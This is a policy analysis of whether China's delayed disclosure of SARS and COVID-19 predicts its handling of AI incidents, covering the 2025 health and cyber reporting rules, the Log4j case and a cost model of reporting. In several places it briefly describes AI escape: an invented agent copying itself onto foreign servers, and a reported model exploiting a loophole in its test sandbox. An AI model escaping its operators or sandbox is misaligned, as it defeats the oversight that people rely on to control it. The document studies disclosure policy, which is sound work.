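Analysts disagree about why China was slow to disclose SARS and COVID-19, and their explanations affect what they should expect of an AI incident. Most have not written about AI. Yanzhong Huang, Michael Swaine and Dali Yang discuss only epidemics, and the campaign groups Freedom House and Human Rights Watch discuss only epidemics and other health scandals. The main exceptions are Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, who argued directly from the two epidemics to AI while at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

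### Concealment as a product of the political system

Huang, who studies global health at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in 2004 that China would probably repeat its "pattern of cover-up and inaction" unless it fundamentally changed its political system and adopted a comprehensive plan for controlling epidemics. By 2019 China had built much of what such a plan would need but had not changed its political system. Officials then covered up the early spread of COVID-19, and Huang concluded that the root cause was still "political and institutional".

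Huang's prediction, made 15 years ahead, deserves more weight than an explanation devised afterwards. China's prompt disclosure of the H7N9 bird flu in 2013 does not fit it easily. Huang's account can explain this if officials hide bad news mainly when they could lose their posts over it, since that virus threatened few careers. Officials might then hide a serious AI incident, because it could threaten many careers.

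In Freedom House's *Beijing Covered Up COVID-19 Once. It Could Happen Again*, published in April 2020, Sarah Cook argues that the Chinese system rewards officials for hiding failure and exaggerating success, and that Xi Jinping's purges of critics had left fewer people at the top who might argue for a change of course. She blames the central government as well as Wuhan. Beijing turned down American offers to send medical experts in early January, and Wuhan officials said they had been slow partly because they needed Beijing's approval.

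Cook also cites a count by the advocacy group Chinese Human Rights Defenders, in which the number of internet users known to be under arrest or to have faced arrest for sharing information about the virus rose from 452 on 2 March 2020 to 897 on 1 April. The epidemic in China was receding by then, so alarm about a growing outbreak cannot explain the later arrests.

According to Huang, no city in mainland China outside Wuhan reported a case until 19 January, although Hong Kong, Thailand and Japan had already found some. People in China joked about a "patriotic virus". Researchers at the University of Hong Kong estimated that five large cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, had received 71 infected travellers between 1 and 17 January. A lack of tests may partly explain why these cities reported no cases, since even Hubei, Wuhan's province, did not get test kits until 16 January.

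Huang also infers that on 7 January Xi told officials to contain the outbreak without spoiling the Spring Festival, a policy known as "intense inside, relaxed outside". This is plausible but unproven, because Xi's exact words are not public and Huang relies on leaks and on what officials did next.

Human Rights Watch finds the same pattern outside epidemics. In Henan province, where blood-selling schemes had spread HIV, officials counted 25,036 carriers in 2004, while local doctors and activists estimated at least a million. For more than a month in 2008, the government stopped domestic media from reporting that contaminated milk powder was poisoning infants. At least six died and about 300,000 fell ill. The milk scandal is closer to an AI incident than SARS is, because a company's product did the harm. Human Rights Watch writes that economic concerns eventually led the authorities to relax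 the ban, so fear of lost trade, which usually favours silence, can apparently also lead officials to allow reporting.

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Drexel and Kelley apply this record to AI. They open with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, where simple safety failures caused an accident that, in their view, authoritarian mismanagement made worse. They fear something similar in China if, for example, an AI-driven cyberattack got out of control or an AI system helped create a deadly pathogen.

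They argue in part that AI accidents are more likely in China. Censors suppress news of disasters, so the public forgets them and cannot press for safer practices, a condition they call "disaster amnesia". For example, after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the wreckage was buried. They also cite a survey by the polling company Ipsos in which nearly four in five people in China believed AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Finally, they expect a country trying to overtake a rival to accept more risk than the leader does.

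Drexel and Kelley also argue that an official who reports bad news risks his position, so he suppresses it and the problem grows. They trace this pattern from the famine of 1959–61 through the HIV scandal to SARS, which they say the government covered up for about four months. They say it followed a similar path with COVID-19, despite having spent $850 million to prevent another SARS-like cover-up. With AI, they see "no reason to expect anything different".

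Their figure of four months for SARS is reasonable if the cover-up lasted until the corrected Beijing count in April 2003. But the health ministry had told the WHO about the outbreak in February, so for much of that period officials were understating the epidemic rather than hiding its existence. Officials could likewise report an AI incident promptly but leave out most of what matters.

In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley added that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely succeed in alerting the public, which probably discourages others from coming forward. Drexel said that other countries would largely have to find their own ways to monitor dangerous developments in Chinese AI laboratories. The United States already monitors Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations in a similar way.

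Drexel and Kelley concede that the potential for AI disaster is "hardly unique to China" and that the United States, as the leader in AI, runs a high risk of damaging failures. This concession matters more now than it did in 2023, because the recent cases that prompted talk of an incident channel involve American systems.

Their picture of a careless Chinese industry is also out of date. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over the previous two years in how people in China's AI sector view and discuss safety. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel co-wrote, acknowledged some growing awareness of safety there. But this change in attitudes weakens only the claim that accidents are more likely in China. An engineer who takes AI safety seriously would still have to report an incident to an official, who would still have a career reason to hide it.

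A comparison of companies gives Drexel and Kelley some support. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products. The American Security Project campaigns for the United States to keep its lead in technology, so it had an interest in the result. Chinese companies could also report risks privately to a ministry instead of publishing them.

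### Bureaucratic delay that China can repair

Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, thinks China's usual crisis procedure failed mainly at one point. Local authorities normally report a crisis upward, and the central government sends investigators. A senior official decides whether to tell the top leaders, who agree on how serious the matter is and put someone in charge. He says the central government largely followed this procedure with COVID-19. The National Health Commission set up a group to manage the outbreak on 1 January 2020, two days after hearing from Wuhan, and organised teams of experts to send there.

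Reporting failed at the start. Under the rules made after SARS, a hospital with an unexplained pneumonia case had to convene its experts within twelve hours and report the case immediately if they could not identify the cause. Hospitals in Wuhan apparently did not do this, and local authorities then added their own layers of expert approval.

Swaine thinks officials could have behaved this way without intending a cover-up. The panic of 2003 gave them reason to insist on clear criteria and agreement among experts before announcing anything. A false alarm just before the Spring Festival would have disrupted travel for huge numbers of people. Zhong Nanshan, the SARS doctor, complained that China CDC was only a technical department under the commission, had to report level by level, and could not speak to the public directly.

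Swaine accepts that fear of passing on bad news might have contributed, but he found no evidence of it in his sources. This is weak evidence that fear was absent, because he relied almost entirely on published Chinese sources, and he acknowledges that the state controls the media. Few officials would have said in print that they kept quiet out of fear.

Swaine also criticizes Beijing, calling the system excessively bureaucratic and blaming national officials for repeating Wuhan's optimistic statements. His disagreement with Huang matters because a government can loosen its reporting criteria or remove a layer of approval without changing its political system. If Swaine is right, similar changes could speed up China's reporting of AI incidents.

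Chinese officials defend the record more strongly. A foreign ministry spokesman called accusations that China lacked transparency "unfair" after the Associated Press reported on internal documents from January 2020 (Associated Press, *China Confronts COVID 19*, 2021). In a 2025 white paper, the Chinese government presents China's research into the virus's origin as a contribution to international cooperation and promises to expose "the mismanaged pandemic response in the United States". Xi has admitted some failures, but he said they were in certain localities, where the response had shown "confusion and disorder". He then called for better laws, laboratories and emergency procedures.

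The dates support this view. The central government reported COVID-19 abroad much sooner after learning of the outbreak than it had with SARS, and each epidemic led to new reporting rules.

The internal documents are the main evidence against blaming the delay on Wuhan. According to one memo, the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials in a teleconference on 14 January that the epidemic was "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003" and passed on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan. Local officials may explain much of the delay before that date, but national leaders were responsible for the six days between the teleconference and the public warning.

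Another problem with applying the official argument to AI is that China repaired its disease reporting after each crisis, so by analogy it would repair its reporting of AI incidents only after the first serious one. Defenders of the argument could answer that Beijing is already learning from accidents in the United States. Mint's *AI race* reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, warns that AI is showing a "self-accelerating trend" and that people might lose control of it.

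Some Chinese scholars also want more disclosure. Writing in the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026), a researcher at a Chinese think tank on international relations asks how the world can avoid an AI "Chernobyl moment", the comparison Drexel and Kelley chose. The researcher proposes that developers of the most capable models publish standardised safety reports and that outside experts check their evaluations. The researcher also calls for the authorities to identify and punish whoever is responsible soon after a major accident. That could make companies more careful, but it would also give them a reason to hide an accident.

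### Better prepared, but not for the first days

The political scientist Dali Yang takes a position between Huang's and Swaine's. In an April 2026 paper, he gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether China will respond better to the next new disease. He compares the system China had in 2019 to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. China's system was impressive, but the first warnings reached Beijing by another route.

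Yang writes that China has since created a national disease control agency and, in 2025, adopted two laws that support earlier reporting and action. Its surveillance now draws on many sources, including fever clinic visits and online medicine sales. In February 2026 the agency announced rewards for those who first report a major outbreak. Yang expects these changes to make it harder for a warning to stay inside one hospital or city.

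Yang has reservations about the first days, when nobody is sure how serious an outbreak is. The disease control agency must uphold the Party's leadership, so its medical judgements remain tied to politics. A law against concealment cannot remove an official's fear of blame. Yang therefore expects China to do well in the middle and later stages of an outbreak, but he calls the beginning "the hardest test". He thinks the most important factor may be whether leaders at several levels are willing to hear bad news early.

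How soon China notifies other countries depends mostly on those first days, so Yang's reservation matters more than his positive answer for predicting how fast it would disclose an AI incident. His positive answer also rests on fever clinics, pathogen laboratories and rules for reporting disease, few of which would help detect an AI agent that had escaped its operators. Yang does not discuss AI, but if China has the same political constraints with AI and less specialised capacity, his analysis suggests an outcome closer to the one Huang would expect.

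### Why epidemics may be a poor guide

A third possibility is that the two epidemics reveal little about AI incidents. Nobody appears to have published the full argument for this view, and some commentary takes the opposite position. For example, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Y. Tony Yang, 2026) recommends the comparison with disease as a basis for policy. But the case against the comparison is serious, and some of the evidence for it comes from work on other subjects.

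The main difference is that a company would probably know about an AI incident first, and its managers could decide not to tell the government at all. In both epidemics, the hospitals and local officials who made the early decisions were already part of the state's chain of command. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, argues that leading companies in both China and the United States do not currently give their governments the information an incident channel would need. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Beijing might therefore disclose an incident late because it did not know about it, and its conduct in 2003 and 2020 would not predict that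 kind of delay.

Foreigners can also observe AI systems in ways they could not observe a Chinese hospital. According to Mint, an American company, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test. No foreign laboratory could have tested the SARS virus in December 2002, because none had a sample. But such tests show what a model can do, not what it has done on a company's servers in China. Outsiders also can't test models they have no access to, which may include a company's most advanced systems.

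Other governments have also handled information badly. Zhong argues in *China and the U.S. blame each other for the coronavirus* that the two countries made similar mistakes in communicating about COVID-19. American AI companies have been slow to disclose some incidents too. If democracies and private companies also delay, China's political system may explain less of its delays than Huang and Cook believe.

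Huang answered part of this in 2020. He agreed that Western governments faced similar pressure to play down the outbreak, but called this "fundamentally different" from China's systematic suppression of information needed to control the disease. American officials who played down the virus could not have the police summon doctors who disagreed.

The evidence that governments and companies everywhere hold back bad news does not fit easily with the claim that epidemics are a poor guide to AI incidents. If such delays are universal, those of 2003 and 2020 reflect ordinary incentives that would also apply to AI. They may then be a better guide to how long disclosure would be delayed, even if they are weaker evidence about the Chinese system in particular.

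Some differences between epidemics and AI incidents could make disclosure slower. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. A government in that position would hesitate to give Washington a Chinese model's logs. The health ministry's records in 2003 would have embarrassed China but revealed little to a commercial or military rival.

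China may also not have had a serious incident to disclose yet. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has asked whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers are debating. According to Mint, this probably won't last, because Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents.

### The points in dispute

Huang, Swaine and Cook disagree about where information stops. Huang believes that Wuhan officials misled the central government, but that the wider political system encouraged them to do it. Swaine emphasises criteria and approvals, and Cook puts more of the blame on Beijing. In an AI incident, information could also stop inside the company. If it stops there or in a city government, Beijing could shorten the delay by demanding faster reports. If it stops in Beijing, better reporting inside China would not help other countries, because the leadership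 would learn of the incident sooner but still withhold the information.

Another question is whether a legal duty or a hotline changes what governments do. Drexel doubted that China would follow international norms on AI without solid verification. Kelley thought that norms would still give other countries a standard for judging China's conduct. China's record under the WHO's rules gives each view some support. China reported H7N9 promptly but gave the WHO information about COVID-19 only after the WHO asked.

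For the incident channel between the United States and China to work, both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said they would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

The third point is how visible an AI incident would be abroad. Drexel and Kelley call for monitoring, which implies that outsiders would see too little without a deliberate effort. The argument from AI's differences depends on foreign victims and researchers often finding out for themselves. An agent that broke into a company's servers in Germany would probably leave traces there, but an accident inside a Chinese laboratory might leave none outside China. Even a victim who found the intrusion might not know that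 an AI system had carried it out, or that the system came from China.

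## Where reports stop in the Chinese system, and whether AI reports would stop there too

In China, a warning about a new disease passes from a doctor to a hospital, then to the local disease control centre, the local government, the National Health Commission and, if serious enough, the top leadership. The online reporting system that China built after SARS allowed hospitals to skip the middle levels, but they did not use it to report the first cases in Wuhan. An AI company's report would follow a different route, with deadlines set in hours, but some of the people handling it would have the same reasons to wait.

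### The health route, level by level

The doctors acted quickly, and the district disease control centre knew of the outbreak by 27 December. Dali Yang told Peaple that the cases reached Hubei's provincial health commission, and that the authorities formed a joint team of provincial and city experts and district staff to investigate. But the report did not leave the province. Yang writes that officials in Wuhan and Hubei knew the disease resembled SARS and at first tried to manage it locally.

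Wuhan's officials and hospitals had ordinary reasons to keep quiet. The city had just hosted the Military World Games, and its leaders were eager to boost the economy. Its annual political meetings were also approaching, when officials want the media to carry good news. Yang thinks nobody needed to order silence, because everyone could have understood what was expected. Hospitals also did not want others to know that their doctors might be infected, and managers at Li Wenliang's hospital tried to stop doctors from wearing face masks.

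The online system could not overcome this, because it contained only what hospitals entered, and a hospital that bypassed the local authorities would have embarrassed its supervisors.

More data would not have helped much either. Officials already had clinical, epidemiological and genetic findings when they met in Wuhan on New Year's Eve and decided to close the market. Yang thinks that they relied too heavily on the market theory, and that experts from Beijing had their expectations confirmed because they depended on the local team for information.

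By 19 January the local and national authorities were preparing to blame each other. Wuhan's authorities said they had done a good job under the leadership of the National Health Commission. The commission said it had also done a good job, but that the main responsibility lay with the local authorities.

According to Yang, Xi Jinping wanted officials to control the outbreak without upsetting the country's stability. Xi later complained that authorities at every level always needed him to decide. But under Xi the Party had issued documents requiring local authorities to report major matters upward for guidance. Faster reporting cannot remove the delay caused by waiting for leaders to decide, and might add to it, since more questions would reach a few busy people.

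### Local concealment or central restraint

The best evidence of local concealment is that the head of the national Center for Disease Control learned of the outbreak from social media. Yang adds that Xi went ahead with a trip to Myanmar in January because national experts, who had only the information from Wuhan, thought the outbreak was limited. The trip is weaker evidence because Xi travelled on 17 and 18 January, three days after the head of the National Health Commission passed on Xi's instructions to the provinces in a teleconference.

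The evidence of restraint by central rather than city authorities includes that teleconference, the commission's 3 January notice forbidding laboratories to publish, and the national broadcast about the eight people whom police had disciplined.

The district centre learned of the outbreak 24 days before Zhong Nanshan announced that the disease spread between people. Those days divide roughly as follows:

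| Period | Days | Who was holding information back |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 30 December | 3 | Local authorities; Beijing did not yet know |
| 30 December to 14 January | 15 | Both: Wuhan hid infected staff, and Beijing restricted laboratories |
| 14 to 20 January | 6 | National authorities, who had raised the alarm internally |

Local concealment alone accounts for an eighth of the delay and central restraint alone for a quarter. The rest required both, because national officials wanted firm evidence of transmission that local officials were withholding. This division is crude because it assumes that either side would have disclosed at once if the other had not obstructed it, but it suggests that a reform aimed only at mayors would leave much of the delay in place.

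### What the two health laws of 2025 changed

China took much longer to rewrite its laws after COVID-19 than after SARS. The health commission published a draft revision of the Infectious Diseases Law in October 2020, but the legislature did not adopt the final version until 30 April 2025 (State Council of China, 2025). Yang attributes the delay to the zero-COVID policy still changing and to the leadership wanting to celebrate its success while the policy lasted, which made it awkward to examine the early mistakes. The Public Health Emergency Response Law followed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

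The first change is that the National People's Congress' *Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2025) makes "sudden infectious diseases of unknown cause" a category of its own. Officials can now apply the strictest controls, those for plague and cholera, before anyone has identified the pathogen. In 2020 they could not do so until the State Council added COVID-19 to the list of notifiable diseases on 20 January. The State Council must still approve the disease control agency's recommendation to apply these controls before the health commission may publish it.

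The second change concerns reporting. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) highlights that hospitals must report an actual or potential emergency online within two hours. That deadline is no shorter than the one hospitals in Wuhan missed under the 2003 regulations. The Public Health Emergency Response Law's protections for reporting matter more. A person who reports an emergency that turns out not to be one bears no legal liability, and nobody may interfere with a report. A county government may skip a level when it reports upward. Local health departments must inform the national authorities at the same time as their own government and the next level up.

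Penalties now extend to lower levels of the system. A hospital that conceals an emergency can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and, in serious cases, lose its licence. Local officials who conceal one, or obstruct someone else's report, face disciplinary punishment.

Several gaps remain:

- A local disease control centre must "immediately" investigate and verify a report before it passes it up, but the law does not limit how long verification may take. Officials who want to wait can go on verifying.
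- The immunity applies to reports made to the authorities. Li Wenliang warned his classmates in a chat group, and the law would not clearly have protected him. It does limit its own penalty for spreading false information to people who do so deliberately, which he did not.
- The army handles its own emergencies under this law and separate military rules. The national health authorities must tell the military about reports they receive, but the law contains no matching duty on the military to tell them. In 2003 military hospitals held back the figures that would have exposed Beijing's outbreak.

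The law allows more levels of government to announce an emergency than the old arrangement did, in which the ministry announced an outbreak or authorised a province to do so. Once a county or city government decides that an emergency has occurred, it must tell the public and the level above it at the same time, and keep publishing updates. A mayor would now find it harder to claim, as Wuhan's officials did in 2020, that he needed Beijing's approval. However, any special provisions on major epidemics in the Infectious Diseases Law take precedence, and a cautious mayor would probably still consult Beijing first.

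Neither law does much directly for other countries. Each has one sentence on China's support for international exchange and cooperation. The Public Health Emergency Response Law does not require China to notify the WHO or another government, which leaves the International Health Regulations as the only source of that duty.

The laws could still speed up notice abroad by getting the news to Beijing sooner. China first gave the WHO information seven days after the district centre learned of COVID-19, and Beijing was unaware for only the first three of those days. If the new rules had worked perfectly, the WHO would have heard up to three days earlier.

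### How a company reports a cyber incident

Chinese law has no general requirement to report AI incidents as such. The closest rules are measures on cybersecurity incidents that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued in September 2025. They took effect on 1 November 2025, the same day as the health emergency law, and apply to anyone who builds, runs or provides services through a network in China, including AI companies.

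The measures sort incidents into four grades. An annex gives examples of what puts an incident in each grade, and an incident needs to meet only one. The thresholds below come from *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025), a summary by the lawyer Samuel Yang (not the political scientist Dali Yang).

| Grade | Direct economic loss | People whose personal data leaked | Complete failure of critical infrastructure |
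|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million yuan | 100 million or more | Over 6 hours |
| Major | Over 20 million yuan | Over 10 million | Over 1 hour |
| Relatively major | Over 5 million yuan | Over 1 million | Over 10 minutes |
| General | Anything less | Anything less | Anything less |

The duty to report begins with incidents classed as "relatively major", and the deadlines depend on who had the incident. The table combines China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, with Mayer Brown's client note, *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025).

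| Who had the incident | First report | Relay to the national level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour, to its regulator and the police | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Central government body or its affiliate | 2 hours, to its own cyberspace office | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Any other network operator | 4 hours, to the provincial cyberspace office | 1 hour | 5 hours |

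Most AI companies would fall in the last row, so on paper the CAC would hear of a grave incident within five hours. The company must also tell the police if it suspects a crime. It can send the basic facts first and add the causes and likely course later. It must submit a full analysis, including who was responsible, within 30 days of resolving the incident. Anyone can also report an incident through the 12387 hotline or website, which gives the CAC something like the health system's direct channel.

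These deadlines are more precise than those for epidemics, where hospitals have two hours to make the first report but the law requires most later steps "immediately". But a company has to grade its incident alone, using its own logs. Mayer Brown describes the one-hour relay to Beijing as covering only the top two grades. If that is right, a "relatively major" incident could lawfully stay in the province, which is where the news from Wuhan stopped. In the China Law Library translation, however, the province passes on every incident it receives, so this is uncertain.

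The provincial office, like a local disease control centre, is part of the province's own Party and government structure. A province that depends on a successful AI company for jobs and prestige would have a reason to accept a low grade for an incident.

### Incidents the cyber rules would miss

The measures define an incident by harm to networks, systems or data that has an adverse effect on "the country, society, and economy". The examples in the annex count Chinese websites, residents and infrastructure. They fit an AI system that knocks out a power grid in Guangdong, but fit much less well with the invented case from the start of this report, in which an agent copies itself onto servers in Germany and Vietnam. If the company suffered no loss and no Chinese network failed, it could grade the event "general" in good faith. Samuel Yang notes that the official reporting website offers only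 the top three grades, which suggests that general incidents need no report, though he advises cautious companies to file one anyway.

A near miss would be even easier to leave unreported. If a model broke out of a test environment and engineers shut it down before it did any damage, none of the thresholds would clearly apply. Kimi K3's exploitation of a loophole in its test environment is the kind of behaviour that would interest other governments but cause no outage or loss. A worried company or regulator could still use the annex's catch-all for "other" threats at each level.

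AI-specific rules do not fill this gap. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI services require providers to act and report to the authorities when they find illegal content or a user breaking the law through their service. The measures were not written for an agent acting against its operator's wishes.

The legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, as described in JETRO's guide for Japanese businesses, *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026). An article on AI in the amended law commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring. The article is a statement of principle and gives companies no deadline or form for reporting.

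An AI incident that did great harm inside China would therefore probably have to be reported within hours, through a channel designed for cyberattacks. An incident that caused harm only abroad, or had not yet caused any, might not trigger a report.

### What the rules provide for foreigners

The cyber measures name the CAC, its provincial offices, the police and industry regulators as recipients of reports. They don't mention foreign governments, foreign victims or international bodies, and they neither require nor forbid informing them. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules.

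| Rule | Must report to | Foreign recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Emergency Response Law (2025) | Disease control centres, health departments, governments | General support for cooperation; no duty to notify |
| Cyber incident measures (2025) | CAC, its provincial offices, police, regulators | None mentioned |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | "Relevant" authorities | No duty to notify |
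| Software vulnerability rules (2021) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Ban on sharing unpublished flaws, except with the product's maker |

Where the rules don't address disclosure abroad, a company has some freedom in theory, but its lawyers would have to consider the State Secrets Law and other limits on sending data abroad. They would probably advise it to ask the CAC first. The CAC would then have to decide or ask someone more senior.

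### The Log4j precedent

The rules on software vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, are the only ones in the table that directly restrict disclosure to foreign recipients. A company that finds a flaw in a product it supplies must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If the flaw is in a component that someone else made, the company must tell the maker immediately. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

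Less than three months later, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that records events in a vast number of programs around the world. The flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. On 24 November 2021 the engineer reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The ministry learned of it from someone else 15 days later, on 9 December, as details were becoming public.

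Later that month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber-threat information. The company said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its procedures.

Alibaba Cloud's offence was failing to tell the ministry. The rules allowed the engineer's report to Apache, and arguably required it, because Apache made the software. The case is often cited as punishment for telling foreigners, which is therefore only partly right. The suspension was also mild, with no reported fine. Still, a manager reading the news would probably have drawn a simpler lesson than a lawyer would, that Beijing expects to be told first.

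The rule could matter in an AI incident. Suppose the agent in the invented case entered the German servers through an unpublished flaw in a widely used program. The Chinese company could tell the program's maker about the flaw, but it could not lawfully explain it to the German firm whose servers the agent was using, or to the German government. It could warn them that something had entered their systems but not explain how, which is what they would most need to know to keep it out.

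Log4j is a poor test of whether a company would admit its own mistake. The flaw was in someone else's product, and finding it reflected well on Alibaba Cloud's engineer, so the company had nothing to hide. The case does show how officials treat a company that tells others about a flaw before it tells the government.

### A company and a mayor

A mayor who hides an outbreak is protecting his career and his city's economy. His superiors decide whether he is promoted, and he may have moved to another post before the consequences appear. Managers at an AI company worry about losing customers and investors, and about the regulator suspending their product. Both the mayor and the managers have a motive to delay reporting until they are sure, and they can justify the delay as careful checking.

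The law gives a company more incentive to report than it gives a mayor. Under the cyber measures, a company that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none. Concealment that leads to serious harm brings a heavier penalty. If personal data are involved, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. A mayor who reports an outbreak promptly avoids punishment for concealment but may still be blamed for the outbreak.

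A company that sells services abroad also has more to gain than most mayors from telling foreigners about an intrusion, because its customers may find the evidence in their own logs and leave if the company hadn't warned them. This could make it quicker to speak than Wuhan's officials were, unless the Log4j case has taught it to wait for the CAC's permission.

On the other hand, a company could hide an AI incident for longer than a mayor can hide an epidemic. Sick people travel, go to other hospitals and infect their doctors, so a mayor can hide an epidemic for only a few weeks. The record of an AI incident may consist of files on the company's own servers, seen by a dozen engineers. If the agent left no obvious damage, the incident might never come to light. A company that expected this would weigh the regulator's leniency against a fair chance that nobody would ever find out.

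## Whether a duty to notify or a hotline shortens the delay

A government that has just learned of an outbreak, or of an AI agent running uncontrolled on foreign servers, can report it immediately or wait. A legal duty to notify or a hotline will shorten the delay only if it makes waiting less attractive.

### The reporting calculation

Let C be the loss that reporting brings in trade, in blame and, with AI, in information given to a rival. Silence costs nothing if nobody finds out. If somebody does, the government suffers C anyway, because trade restrictions follow whoever breaks the news, and it suffers a further loss, B, for having hidden the event. If p is the chance of discovery, a government that weighs only these losses will report when

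C < p × (C + B)

Suppose that reporting an outbreak would cost a country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism, and that getting caught hiding it would cost another $3 billion. The government puts the chance of discovery at 25%. Silence then has an expected cost of a quarter of $5 billion, or $1.25 billion, so the government keeps quiet. It would have to think discovery more than 40% likely before reporting became cheaper. Any one of three changes would reverse the decision:

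| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 25% of $5 billion = $1.25 billion | Silence |
| Outside monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 50% | $2 billion | 50% of $5 billion = $2.5 billion | Reporting |
| Other countries hold back, so reporting costs only $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 25% of $3.5 billion = $0.88 billion | Reporting |
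| A penalty adds $4 billion to the cost of getting caught | $2 billion | 25% of $9 billion = $2.25 billion | Reporting |

The IHR raise p, because the WHO can act on unofficial reports, and are meant to lower C by discouraging needless restrictions. They contain no penalty. A duty without a penalty still adds to B, because a government caught hiding an outbreak has also broken a commitment, but it probably doesn't add much.

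Officials wait a week to see whether an epidemic goes away, and seldom plan to hide it for good. In the same example, a week's wait saves $2 billion if the outbreak ends unnoticed and costs an extra $3 billion if the news gets out. With a 30% chance of the first and a 20% chance of the second, the expected gain and loss are both $0.6 billion. If the chance of the news getting out is only 10%, the expected loss falls to $0.3 billion, so the official does better by waiting and faces the same choice a week later. A long delay can therefore consist of several short ones, each of which looked reasonable at the time. The calculation also leaves out the harm to other countries, which a government has no selfish reason to count unless those countries can penalize it.

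An AI incident may be easier to hide than an outbreak, because discovery is unlikely if the only evidence is on a company's own servers. But a foreign government that traces an intrusion to China may take it for an attack by the Chinese state. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Nobody mistook SARS for an act of war while it was spreading, so the consequences of being caught hiding an AI incident could be much worse.

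### Evidence that governments respond to these costs

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested whether incentives affect reporting, using the meningitis reports that African countries sent to the WHO from 1966 to 2002. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements from 1988, which gave countries more reason not to report the disease. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme rewarded countries that reported outbreaks by supplying them with vaccine.

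The study used regressions to compare each country with itself over time. Reporting fell after the pilgrimage rules, especially among countries that had reported relatively few cases in earlier years. After the vaccine scheme began, reporting rose among countries that had not reported outbreaks before. The study concluded that such incentives probably matter more in the long run than help with surveillance does.

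The result is suggestive because the two changes pushed in opposite directions and reporting moved as expected each time. But the study had data only on reported cases, so it cannot fully separate a country that hid meningitis from one that had less of it. The vaccine scheme also offered a benefit that has no obvious equivalent for an AI incident. A foreign government could offer technical help, but a Chinese company might see that as an attempt to inspect its model.

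Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist, examined a wider range of diseases in *Concealing Disease* (2019). She coded how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that both weak surveillance and reluctance to report contributed to delays. She concluded that better laboratories would not be enough unless governments also faced lower economic costs for reporting. A study of this kind has to infer motive from a country's circumstances, so the size of the effect of reluctance is uncertain.

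Worsnop's earlier work explains why the costs are hard to lower. In a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, she traced many trade and travel barriers to politics in the countries that imposed them, where governments with weak health systems used the barriers as political cover. She later argued that the WHO's emergency declaration during the 2014 Ebola epidemic itself provoked more barriers. A government deciding whether to report therefore cannot rely on the WHO's advice to protect its trade.

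### What the duty achieved with H7N9 and COVID-19

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bound China during both the H7N9 bird flu outbreak and COVID-19. China reported H7N9 without being asked, two days after the laboratory result, but gave the WHO information on COVID-19 only after a request, four days after Beijing heard from Wuhan. The duty to notify seems to have worked best when officials had nothing to decide, as with a new influenza.

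The WHO's right to demand an answer may have helped in January 2020, when China replied within two days. But China's health ministry had also replied quickly in 2003, when it had no duty to. According to the WHO's chronology of SARS, its Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease in Guangdong on 10 February 2003, and the ministry sent figures the next day. Guangdong held its press conference that same day, so the figures were about to become public anyway. In both years, the WHO heard from Beijing after the news had leaked.

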